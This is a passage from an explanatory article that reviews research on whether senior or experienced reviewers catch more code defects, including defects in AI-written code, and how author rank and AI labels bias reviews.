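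In a second analysis, Turzo and Bosu came closer to measuring defects by examining what made a comment more likely to concern a functional defect than something else. Coding experience did not clearly affect how often reviewers commented on functional defects rather than documentation or code structure, but experienced coders raised fewer false alarms for each functional defect they identified. Reviewers who had written more of the file were more likely to point out a functional defect than to start a discussion. The analysis covers only the comments reviewers made, so it leaves out defects that everyone overlooked.

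### Security defects in Chromium

Finding security defects takes specific knowledge, so they are a good test of whether general experience is enough. In a 2014 study, researchers examined 159,254 code reviews from the Chromium browser project and 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had security experience, meaning they had previously helped review fixes for vulnerabilities.

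However, files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after accounting for file size. Reviewers may pay less attention when they know others are looking, but it seems at least as likely that risky files attract more reviewers. If risky files also attract reviewers with security experience, the study would understate how much that experience helps, making its finding of a benefit more convincing.

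In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one, all from the related Chromium OS operating system project. They found the first group by searching comments from 404,878 reviews for words such as "overflow" and "race", then reading the results. They found the second by taking 239 security defects that the project had fixed and tracing them back to the reviews that missed them, using a modified version of SZZ. When a fix only added code, they traced the lines on either side of it, which avoids the blind spot described above, and they checked every result by hand. Because the two groups came from separate searches, 516 out of 890 is not a detection rate.

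Reviewers here were more likely to catch the defect if they had taken part in a larger share of the file's earlier reviews (odds ratio 1.83). How much of the file they had written made no clear difference.

In contrast, reviewers who had done more reviews overall were more likely to miss the defect. The odds ratio was 0.99, but this seems to apply to each additional review, and some reviewers had done several hundred. Over 100 reviews, it would cut the odds of catching a defect by about 60%, although rounding makes that figure very uncertain. The model included past reviews but not past commits because the two were so closely related, so the result may also apply to coding experience.

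The Chromium OS result contradicts the Mozilla study, in which people who had done more reviews missed fewer bugs. Paul and colleagues suggest that busy reviewers may get tired or rush, or that ordinary reviewing does not build the skills needed for security, but they did not test these explanations. The workload explanation fits the Mozilla results fairly well, because that study measured each reviewer's queue separately from experience. The Chromium OS study did not measure current workload, so a high number of past reviews may partly identify people who had too much to do.

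The type of defect could also explain the result. Chromium OS reviewers caught all 53 uses of dangerous functions in the data and 109 of 122 synchronization faults, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. But they caught only 9 of 81 faults in checking input and 8 of 66 in controlling access. The researchers note that reviewers can spot the easier types from a few lines of code, while the harder ones require running the program or understanding more of it. Their model for predicting whether reviewers would catch a defect did not include its type. If the most active reviewers handled more of the code for logins and permissions, they could have missed more defects than their colleagues even if they were better at finding defects.

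### When better reviewers get harder changes

Statisticians call this problem confounding: a third factor, here the difficulty of the change, affects both who does the review and how it turns out. In the invented example below, seniors and juniors each review 100 changes, and seniors get most of the hard ones. The percentages show how often a defect escapes review.

| | Hard changes | Escapes from hard changes | Easy changes | Escapes from easy changes | Total escapes |
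|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seniors | 80 | 20%, or 16 | 20 | 4%, or 0.8 | 16.8 |
| Juniors | 20 | 30%, or 6 | 80 | 6%, or 4.8 | 10.8 |

Seniors do better than juniors on both hard and easy changes, but they let through more defects in total. A manager who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that juniors were the safer reviewers. If each group had reviewed 50 hard and 50 easy changes, seniors would have let defects through in 12 changes and juniors in 18.

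Confounding can flatter seniors too. If they mostly review code by other experienced engineers, there may be fewer defects for them to miss.

Researchers try to correct for this by comparing changes that are similar on recorded measures. For example, the Mozilla study adjusted for the number of lines and files, and the Chromium OS study for the complexity of the code. But difficulty is hard to measure. Three lines that alter how a shop rounds its prices may be harder to review than 300 lines of new help pages. And when a team lead gives a change to a senior engineer because "this part always breaks", the records rarely include that reason.

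Random assignment would remove the problem. For each change, a company could list everyone qualified to review it, pick one at random, and later count the defects that escaped. Seniors and juniors would then get equally difficult changes on average, even when the difficulty came from something nobody had thought to measure. Errors in tracing defects would also distort the comparison less, because they should affect both groups about equally.

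Such a trial would not need to be very large. If seniors missed defects in 12% of the changes they reviewed and juniors in 18%, about 550 changes per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided many different people did the reviews. The Microsoft study included almost 93,000 reviews from Bing alone. But a trial that compared only seniors with juniors would not show whether seniority or familiarity with the file made the difference. To separate the two, the company would need to assign each change at random to one of four groups of reviewers: seniors who had reviewed the file before, seniors who had not, juniors who had, and juniors who had not. None of the studies of Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenDev and Chromium assigned reviewers at random.

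## Does experience still help when an AI wrote the code?

The evidence so far comes from reviews of human-written code. Experience could be more useful with AI-written code, because someone who has watched many systems fail may be slower to trust code that merely looks right. It could also be less useful, because veterans have spent years learning to spot the mistakes people make, and an AI may make different ones. Researchers have barely tested either possibility. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded the experience of people working with AI-written code, but most measured something other than defects found.

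### Faults in AI-written code

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira and Vieira, 2026), a study of 86,726 faulty pieces of code from seven AI models, found that the code often lacked basic checks on its input or its use of memory. Human reviewers often miss faults like these, as the vacation-software experiment and the Chromium OS records showed.

But Nogueira and Vieira studied only code that failed to compile or failed while running. Most programmers would notice such a failure before asking for a review. The code that reaches a reviewer compiles and runs, and it may have a different mix of faults.

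Older studies disagree about how unusual AI faults are. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarize several of them in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*. One found that Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, made many of the same mistakes as people, but also produced duplicated blocks and irrelevant helper functions. Another listed ten bug patterns that differed from those in human code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) also reports that the most common defects in human-written Python and Java differed substantially from those in the output of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder.

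Such findings go out of date quickly. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a program written entirely by AI, points out that one earlier comparison of defects rests mainly on code from the time of ChatGPT-3.5. Nobody has a reliable count of the bugs in real projects that come from AI-written code. Ji and colleagues used a program that guesses whether code was written by AI, and it attributed about 11% of one set of recorded bugs and 6% of another to AI. Programs of this kind probably miss a lot of code from newer models, since one indicated that AI-written code became rarer between 2021 and 2025, which is hard to believe.

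Newer models have also changed which faults are left for people to find. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers on bugs from real pull requests. The five most important findings from Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting the change and 64.2% of those found only afterwards. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. The percentages leave out bugs that nobody ever found, so they aren't full detection rates.

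If a company runs such a tool before human review, it needs its reviewers mainly to catch what the tool misses. In the researchers' own internal projects, fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. Diagnosing the rest took deeper knowledge of the subject, more of the surrounding code, or evidence from running the program. For those bugs, familiarity with the system may matter more than seniority.

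### Code that nobody worked out

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it first, or the change probably won't work. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) calls this a built-in "control gate". AI removes this gate, so a change can pass every automated test without anyone understanding it, and a reviewer can wrongly believe they understand it.

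In the online shop example, the reviewer asked what happens when a holiday falls on a Sunday. An author who worked out the delivery rule herself might know the answer at once, or realize that she had forgotten the case. An author who took the forty lines from an AI assistant may have to read them as unfamiliar code. The reviewer then has to work out the rule alone, which takes longer than checking someone else's reasoning.

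Spinellis also argues that faults in AI-written code are harder to see than human ones. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as tiredness or a misread specification, and a reviewer may catch them by thinking differently. A language model builds its output from likely continuations, so even its faulty code tends to look right. Spinellis expects junior programmers to be most at risk, because people with little skill tend to overestimate their ability. That would favor senior reviewers, but he bases the argument on general psychology and has no measurements of programmers to support it.

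Practitioners report that they review AI-written code differently. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. When asked what evidence would be enough to approve a change, 55% chose their own reasoning through critical cases for AI-written changes, compared with 29% for human-written ones. If doubts remained, 44% would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one. They also gave less weight to the author's track record for AI-written changes. The survey measured opinions, and reviewers who intend to reason through every critical case may not manage it when they are short of time.

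### Plausible but wrong

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested whether programmers can tell if plausible AI output is correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result. Two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the assertions for short Python functions. The 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, judged ten assertions each.

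One function checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given distance. An AI-written assertion for it skips all pairs of equal numbers, when it should only avoid comparing an entry with itself. If the list contains 2 twice, the function correctly reports a close pair, but the assertion wrongly rejects the answer. Only 18% of the participants who saw a wrong assertion for this function noticed the error.

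Overall, participants rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but not well. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. They spent an average of 123 seconds on the wrong assertions they caught and 97 seconds on those they accepted. Plain-English explanations, also mostly AI-written, did not improve accuracy overall, and incomplete ones made participants more confident than no explanation did.

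Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience, Python expertise, practice at writing assertions or use of AI predicted accuracy. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether experience helps people find faults in AI output, but it is a weak test of seniority. Most participants had one to ten years of experience, and the average age was 27. Each saw only about five wrong assertions, too few to measure one person's ability well. An assertion is also much smaller than a real code change, and judging one takes no knowledge of a larger system.

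Real code changes are often more complicated, which probably makes errors harder to catch. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment with 385 people in which reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites two other studies for the claim that both novices and experts have difficulty detecting errors in AI-written code. That doesn't settle whether experience helps, because the errors could still be easier for experts to detect than for novices.

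### How well authors know the code they prompted for

A reviewer usually knows less about a change than its author does. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how much difference this makes when the author has used AI. They tested 35 students, university staff and professional developers on three small Java tasks: removing the line break at the end of a text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the remaining one.

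The experimenter then inserted faults into working solutions to all three tasks, for example by swapping a plus for a minus or reversing a condition. Participants had to find the faults by reading the code. The researchers had hidden the purpose of the experiment until then, so that nobody would study their code unusually closely.

| Code | Faults found | Average time spent | Share of marked faults that were false alarms |
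|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Produced by the participant with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| New to the participant | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

A reviewer often starts with code they have never seen, while the person who submitted an AI-assisted change has at least prompted for the code and tried it out. In this experiment, people missed 20% of the faults in code they had produced with AI and 33% of the faults in code that was new to them, although they spent 60% longer on the new code. AI had also generated the new code for two of the three tasks, so participants were in much the same position as a reviewer of an AI-assisted change. A senior engineer reviewing such a change would start at a disadvantage to its author, even if the author was a junior who had let the AI write most of it.

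However, the experiment probably exaggerates the author's advantage. The experimenter inserted the faults after the participants had finished, so participants could notice that a line had changed. They reported remembering the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own code and 34% of those they found in code they had produced with AI. Memory would not help in the same way with a fault that was there from the start, and an author might even remember the faulty line and take it for correct. The new code also contained five faults instead of four, so anyone who stopped after finding four could score no higher than 80%.

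How well authors understood their code depended on how they had used the AI. Participants took longer to find each fault if more of their final code came from the AI, or if they had copied more of the task description into their prompts. Ten participants said in interviews they had checked the AI's code only superficially. An author who delegates nearly everything to the AI may therefore know little more about the code than the reviewer.

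The researchers used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, on their own computers with its reasoning mode turned off. It failed the grading task at the first attempt in all ten of their trial runs, so participants often had to work out what had gone wrong. A stronger model would need less correction, which could leave authors with less understanding of their code. Oertel and colleagues also suggest that better code might instead be easier to follow because it would be closer to what developers expect.

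### More years, slower reviews?

Oertel and colleagues also looked at who found faults quickly. They fitted a statistical model to the time each person took per fault found, using years of professional experience and participants' ratings of their own coding proficiency from 1 to 5. The model also included proficiency in Java and in using AI, the task, the kind of code and a few other factors. With everything else held constant, each extra year of experience went with about 5% more time per fault, and each extra point of proficiency with about 37% less:

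time per fault ≈ baseline × 1.053^(years) × 0.627^(proficiency points)

Experience and proficiency can have opposite effects in the model, even though people usually become more proficient with experience, because the 5% figure compares people who gave themselves the same proficiency rating. Suppose two engineers both rate themselves 4, and one has 3 years of experience and the other 13. The model predicts that the second will take about 68% longer per fault. If the second engineer instead rated themselves 5, the predicted time would be only about 5% longer.

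The model doesn't predict that programmers slow down over their careers. If they typically gained one point of proficiency every five years, the model would associate five more years of experience with about 19% less time per fault, because the benefit of greater proficiency would outweigh the penalty for added experience. If they gained a point only every nine years, the two effects would cancel out. The result suggests that more years of experience don't help without a matching gain in skill, which is consistent with the older experiments on human-written code.

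The researchers did not test why people with more years of experience worked more slowly. Perhaps people who took longer to reach a given level tend to learn more slowly. Some veterans may spend most of their time in meetings and have less recent practice, or they may check more carefully.

Oertel and colleagues measured the time taken per fault found, not the share of faults found. By this measure, someone who finds all four faults in four minutes takes 60 seconds per fault, while someone who finds two in 80 seconds and then stops takes 40 and looks better despite missing half. The paper did not report whether experienced participants found a larger or smaller share of the faults, so its result can't show that experience makes reviewers miss more.

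The 5% figure is tentative because it comes from comparisons among only 35 people, including students whose professional experience was mostly part-time or nonexistent. Experience, general proficiency, Java proficiency and AI proficiency overlap, and with so few people a model may not reliably separate their effects. In this model, people who rated their Java proficiency higher were slower to find faults in Java code, which is strange, though the effect was not statistically significant. The model also averaged over all three kinds of code, while a reviewer needs to be good at reading new code in particular.

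In a second model, which excluded the new code and added participants' ratings of how well they understood their solutions, the effect of experience fell to about 3% a year and was no longer statistically significant. The effect of proficiency was much more robust, at 34% less time per point.

That makes proficiency the more convincing of the two findings, but a company could not simply ask its engineers to rate themselves. Participants in an experiment had little reason to exaggerate. Engineers might well overrate themselves if a high rating let them approve changes, or underrate themselves if it meant twenty extra reviews a week.

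### Fixing bugs with and without AI

An earlier experiment compared novices with experienced programmers more directly, but it did not involve code review. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) gave 25 programmers up to two hours to repair nine faulty programs. Ten could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 15 had no AI. A program prover checked mathematically whether each repaired program met its specification.

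Novices solved more tasks with AI than without it, while programmers with at least five years of experience did better without it, though the difference was smaller. Overall, the group without AI solved more tasks, and nobody with AI solved the hardest task. In several sessions, the AI kept giving wrong advice and the programmer kept following it.

Experienced programmers sent the AI about 5 prompts each and copied its output less than once on average, while novices sent about 25 prompts and copied its output ten times. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that experienced people recognize useful advice sooner. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that experienced programmers solved fewer tasks when they had AI. They may instead have lost time using a tool they did not need.

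This experiment measured successful repairs, not detection. Participants knew that every program had a bug, and the prover's output identified the part that had failed its check, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether anything is wrong. The researchers split 25 people by both AI access and experience, which left some groups so small that one or two unusual participants could have changed the result, and they rightly avoided statistical tests. They recruited through calls to students and researchers, personal contacts and users of Eiffel, an uncommon programming language, so the experienced participants may not resemble senior engineers at a large company. Programmers with long experience of Eiffel seemed to benefit most from AI, although the results varied too much to be sure. If that finding is real, knowing the language well matters more than years of programming in general.

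### Agent-authored changes in open-source projects

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) uses project records up to August 2025 to study how people handled 9,427 agent-authored changes from 1,391 projects. It compares "core" developers, roughly the top fifth by share of their project's pull requests written or reviewed, with everyone else, labeled "peripheral". These labels are closer to familiarity with a project than to seniority, since a director with thirty years in the industry could be peripheral.

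Core developers were more thorough than peripheral developers. On changes that received comments, they left a median of 3.6 comments per change, compared with 2.0 for peripheral developers. They edited the agent's code in 28% of the changes they accepted, compared with 24%. They were also less likely to accept a change without running any automated checks (11% compared with 19%).

None of these findings measures the share of errors that reviewers catch. In a hand-sorted sample of comments, the two groups raised a similar mix of issues. The figures on automated checks come from cases where the same person gave the agent its task and accepted the result, so they describe authors' habits more than independent review. Core developers may also work on projects that run more checks by default.

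*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) found a similar pattern in how people check AI-written code for themselves. It surveyed 162 people who build software mainly by prompting an AI, divided equally into non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups reported similar views of the code's quality. But about 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers. These are self-reports, and the gap between a professional and someone who cannot program is far wider than the gap between a senior and a mid-level engineer.

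In many open-source projects, perhaps nobody reads AI-generated code closely. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, excluded changes that only bots had reviewed, then inspected 717 of the rest by hand. In 79% of the accepted ones, they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or edited the code. The records don't show whether the agent got those changes right the first time or the reviewer barely looked.

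Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Only 36% of the rejected changes had clearly failed because of the agent's work. Others were duplicates, out of date or abandoned, and a third had no visible explanation. A company that judged its reviewers by how many AI-written changes they rejected would learn little about how many defects they caught.

Reviewers can use their knowledge of a project to add to an agent's work. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) automatically searched 92,042 comments on agent-authored changes and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the search misses many such references. In one comment, on an agent's documentation update, the reviewer pointed to a more commonly used function in a file the agent had not touched. Human-authored changes attracted similar comments, so Farrag's results don't show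 that knowledge of the project matters more when an agent wrote the code.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have asked reviewers of different seniority to find defects in real AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues compare eight earlier studies of how people trust, check or review AI-written code, and describe none as varying the reviewer's seniority. Two of the eight tested only students. An experiment from November 2026, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, varied the supposed author's job title, not the reviewer's.

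An experiment to test whether AI changes the value of seniority would need both human-written and AI-written code. If seniors found more defects than juniors only in the AI-written changes, that would support a rule requiring senior sign-off on those changes. If seniors had the same advantage with both, a company would have just as much reason to send them human-written changes. The defects should also be the AI's own mistakes, because an error planted by an experimenter, such as a plus sign swapped for a minus, may be easier to spot than a plausible misunderstanding of how the company handles time zones.

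The study would have to be large. A company needed about 550 reviews per group to detect the six-point advantage that seniors had in the earlier example. It would need roughly four times as many reviews in total to show that this advantage exists for AI-written code but not for human-written code. A company with thousands of engineers could collect that many during ordinary work, but a university team that pays volunteers by the hour probably could not.

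## Do the author's rank or an AI label change how code is reviewed?

When a rule sends junior engineers' AI-assisted changes to senior colleagues, the reviewers know before reading any code that the author is junior and that AI helped. If the holiday change arrives in Ruth's queue marked for sign-off, she might read it more suspiciously and catch the time-zone defect. Or she might think less of the code without finding anything wrong, which wouldn't help the shop's customers. Researchers can separate the effect of these labels from that of code quality by showing everyone the same code and changing only the description of its author.

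### The same code under two job titles

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, by Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, reports one such experiment, conducted at Microsoft in late 2025. In it, 447 of the company's software engineers each reviewed four short changes. Each change had a fictional author, either a Level 1 engineer (the lowest rank in the study) or a Principal Engineer (the highest), and a description that stated whether the author had used AI. Every participant saw all four combinations of rank and AI use, matched with the four changes at random.

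The AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. On average, participants rated AI users' competence 0.03 standard deviations lower, with a margin of error from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher. The researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed the label, so some may have overlooked it. Others clearly saw it, since 12% of optional written responses about AI-labeled changes mentioned AI, compared with 3% of those about other changes.

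The job title did affect the ratings. Participants rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the author's title was Level 1 engineer, and they rated that author as less competent. The gap in competence ratings was 0.18 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen competence rating would be higher for a Principal Engineer than for a Level 1 engineer about 55% of the time. This bias is small, and it is presumably smaller between neighboring ranks.

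The average may understate the effect on people who noticed the title. After each review, participants chose the author's level from four options, and only 48% of the answers were right. Butler and colleagues think people treated this as a question about how good the author seemed, because the answers followed the ratings of the code more closely than the real titles. The wording may also have confused people by directing them to the commit message (the description of the change), when the title was at the top of the page.

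Despite the lower ratings, there was no detectable difference between junior and senior authors in how many comments reviewers left or how willing they were to recommend the author for a job. The junior title therefore seems to have affected reviewers' opinions more than their behavior, although the number of comments doesn't show how many defects they found.

Senior and junior reviewers showed no detectable difference in bias. However, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, because a difference between two groups' biases is about twice as hard to measure precisely as the overall bias.

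An experiment with students found no clear effect of the author's rank on review decisions. *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) had 37 students review six bug fixes for a Java charting program while a device tracked their eyes. Some fixes were attributed to a "Senior Developer" paid $100 an hour, and others to a "Developer" paid $40. The students judged 68% of the "senior" fixes correctly and 65% of the "junior" ones. They accepted 54% of the senior fixes and 57% of the junior ones, and spent about seven minutes on each kind. They looked somewhat more at the relevant parts of the program when the author was labeled senior, but this did not measurably change their decisions.

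The student experiment's small size could by itself explain why the results disagree. With 222 reviews, it had perhaps a one in four chance of detecting a bias as small as the one at Microsoft, and the students did tend to rate the "senior" code slightly higher. Its accuracy result is also imprecise, since it would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 18 percentage points. Butler and colleagues suggest that the results disagree because students are less used to workplace hierarchies than professionals are, which may also be true.

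Records from real reviews show a larger gap between ranks than the Microsoft experiment does. Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, studied how much reviewers at Google pushed back on authors' code. Butler and colleagues cite this research as finding that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of strong pushback than junior ones, after adjusting for differences between the changes. Butler and colleagues estimate that bias against juniors whose code is identical to seniors' could explain about a third of the gap, but this is very rough because it compares ratings in an experiment with conflict in real reviews. Some of the extra pushback on juniors' code may well have been justified.

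### The bugs nobody counted

The Microsoft experiment came close to testing senior sign-off directly. Three of its four code changes contained seeded bugs, eight in total. One change, which calculates how many small boxes to use once the big ones run out, wrongly reports failure when there are exactly enough small boxes. The researchers knew the reviewers' ranks: 10% were Level 1, 35% Level 2, 31% Senior, and 24% Principal or above. Reviewers attached their comments to particular lines, so someone could work out which bugs each reviewer had found.

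But neither the paper nor its appendices report how many bugs the reviewers found, overall or by rank. The researchers were studying bias in ratings, so they didn't need those counts. The counts would probably be more useful than any of the reported results to someone deciding whether to require senior sign-off.

The experiment had enough reviewers to make comparing detection rates by seniority worthwhile. If individual reviewers' rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, comparing the roughly 200 reviewers below Senior with the nearly 250 at Senior or above would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 7 points. In the vacation-software experiment, the gap had to be 23 points for the same chance of detection.

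Even so, the count could miss bugs that reviewers noticed, because comments were optional for just over half of the reviews and some people left none on code with bugs in it. The three changes with bugs came from studies published in 2019 and 2020, before today's AI assistants, so none of the bugs was an AI's own mistake, however the code was labeled. The code was also short and self-contained, like the code in the older experiments.

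### Who thinks less of AI users?

An earlier experiment at a large Chinese technology company did find a penalty for using AI. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), 1,026 engineers rated the same Python code, which was described as written either with or without AI. On average, they rated the author's competence 9% lower when told the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

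*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the average competence rating fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale, but ratings of the work itself hardly differed. Engineers who had not adopted AI rated competence 0.90 points lower, while those who had adopted it did not rate it significantly lower.

This fits the Microsoft result fairly well. Only 41% of engineers at the Chinese company had tried its AI coding assistant after a year, whereas 98% of the Microsoft participants used AI to generate code at least occasionally. The Microsoft experiment was easily large enough to detect a penalty of the size found in China. Reviewers' own use of AI is the most likely explanation for the different results, but it may not be the whole explanation because the companies differed in other ways.

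The reviewer's seniority may also matter. Gai told HR Reporter, in *‘Competence penalty’*, that the penalty came most often from senior male engineers who had not adopted AI. She gave no figures by rank. If she is right, such engineers, when asked to approve AI-assisted changes, would doubt the author but not necessarily the code, so they would have little reason to look harder for defects.

The penalty could also make people less willing to admit that they used AI. A sign-off rule depends on their honesty, because a reviewer often can't tell from the code whether AI was used. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) adds that generation, prompting and manual editing can be so mixed that it is hard to say where AI assistance ends. Gai warned that if employers require disclosure, some people will avoid AI and others will lie about how much they use it. In a survey of 919 engineers at the same company,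 61% of those who expected almost no penalty used AI, compared with 33% of those who expected a large one. A sign-off rule would give authors another reason not to disclose AI use, since they would avoid the wait for a senior reviewer.

Many open-source projects ask for disclosure anyway. Of the 281 AI policies studied in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), 137 require contributors to disclose their use of AI. Spec Kit, one project quoted in *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), warns that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". This assumes that reviewers will review code differently if they know AI was used.

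### Longer looks at AI-labeled code

Reviewers seem to spend more time on code labeled as AI-generated. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations, with an average of seven years of experience, as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code before late 2021, but the researchers labeled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

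Participants looked longer at passages with the AI label. The difference was negligible for short, simple code but grew with complexity. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one 25-line passage. One game developer said he would assume a person had a reason for writing strangely complicated code, but he would not assume the same of an AI.

The extra time did not come with measurably more thorough reading. The researchers measured how far participants' eyes jumped between the points where they rested, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long jumps suggest skimming. The AI label made no detectable difference to the length of the jumps, although many participants said they had reviewed AI-labeled code more carefully.

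This measure can miss a real improvement. A reviewer who reads a difficult passage twice with equal care takes longer and may find more defects, but the average jump length stays the same. But some of the extra time may have had little to do with suspicion. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their reviews. Some went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they matched. Participants who reviewed the same passage without a label had no prompt to compare it with.

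We don't know whether the extra time helped, because Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many of the faults seeded in the files the participants found. They also told participants beforehand that their performance would not be assessed. In Baum's experiment, people who spent longer reviewing tended to find more defects.

The label also changed what some people looked for. Twenty participants said it did not change their criteria. "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code," said a software engineer with 12 years of experience. The other 12 participants did change their criteria. Those who trusted AI expected few logical errors and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who distrusted it concentrated on logic. A senior reviewer who trusts AI might therefore spend extra time on an AI-assisted change and still pay less attention to logical errors that could take down a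 checkout page.

Project records also suggest that AI-written code gets more attention. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which human reviewers took more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. But that code may really have had more problems, unlike the labeled passages in the eye-tracking experiment.

### What a rule based on the author's rank could miss

For a company considering senior sign-off, the junior title looks like more of a problem than the AI label. Hiding job titles in the review tool would not solve it if the rule covered only junior and mid-level engineers, as Amazon's reportedly did, because a request for sign-off would reveal that the author was not senior. If the rule covered everyone's AI-assisted changes, the request would reveal only that the author had used AI.

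A low opinion of the author could help if it made reviewers search harder, but Microsoft's reviewers left no more comments on juniors' code, and the students spent no longer on it. A low opinion could also do harm, because a reviewer who expects poor code may ask for changes to code that is correct.

The greater risk may come from senior engineers' own AI-assisted changes, which such a rule would leave to ordinary review. If reviewers think better of identical code when its author is senior, they may also check it less carefully. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured how many defects reviewers miss in senior authors' AI-assisted changes. However, some of Khojah's participants said they review changes less thoroughly when they come from senior colleagues or people they know. The equal comment counts at Microsoft and the students' similar accuracy are evidence against the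 idea, but neither result is precise enough to rule it out.

The effect would not have to be large to matter. Suppose juniors' AI-assisted changes contain 30 defects, and senior reviewers catch 70% of them before signing off, so 9 escape. Suppose also that senior engineers check the AI's output better before they submit it, so the same number of their changes contains only 20 defects. If reviewers trust the senior engineers and catch only half of those, 10 escape. The senior engineers' changes would then cause more failures, even though they started with fewer defects.

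## What happens when AI-assisted changes all go to a few senior reviewers?

If most of a company's programmers use AI and a sign-off rule lets only a few engineers approve the results, those engineers will have less time for each change. Even with enough time, their attention may fade partway through a long review. They may also approve changes when dozens of colleagues are waiting that they would otherwise have questioned.

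These problems often occur together, but they need different remedies. Splitting a large change into five small ones, for example, may help a reviewer whose attention is fading, but it doesn't reduce the number of lines to review.

### Reading speed

Some of the best data on reading speed come from a training course called the Personal Software Process. Programmers on the course typically write ten small programs and record their time and defects. From the seventh program onwards, they review their own code before compiling it, and the usual advice is to read no more than 200 lines an hour. Because they also record the defects found later, in compiling and testing, researchers can estimate what share of the defects each review caught.

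Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, analyzed more than 900 of these code reviews. Programmers who read faster than the recommended speed removed 42% to 44% of the defects, depending on the programming language and the treatment of outliers, while those who kept to it removed 52% to 55%. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of programs from the course, one of 371 and one of 246, and found that speed still mattered after they accounted for each developer's ability.

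Paulk judged programmers' ability by the quality of their first three programs. Ability made no detectable difference to the share of defects they caught in code reviews, but reading speed did. Skill could still matter when senior developers review other people's code, because the programmers in this study were all reviewing their own. Better programmers may have left fewer defects, and those that remained may have been harder to see.

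Review speed didn't explain much either. The split between fast and slow reviews accounted for only 2% to 3% of the variation in detection rates, and Paulk found no speed at which reviews suddenly got worse. The programmers also chose their own speed, so the slower ones may have found more errors partly because they were more careful.

Smart Bear, a company that sells code review software, gave similar advice in CM Crossroads after studying 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months. It recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time and reading no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It suggests that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

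Smart Bear measured how many defects reviewers found per thousand lines, not the share of existing defects they caught, so fast reviews may have found fewer partly because people read quickly through code with few defects. The company also reported that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour. Conley, who discussed the study on his blog, was bothered by how steady this rate was because he expected it to vary with code quality and reviewer experience.

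### Attention during a long review

Smart Bear also advises reviewers to stop after an hour. It derived this limit from its other two, since 400 lines take an hour to review at 400 lines an hour, and not from measurements of fatigue. It also says that performance generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes of concentrated effort.

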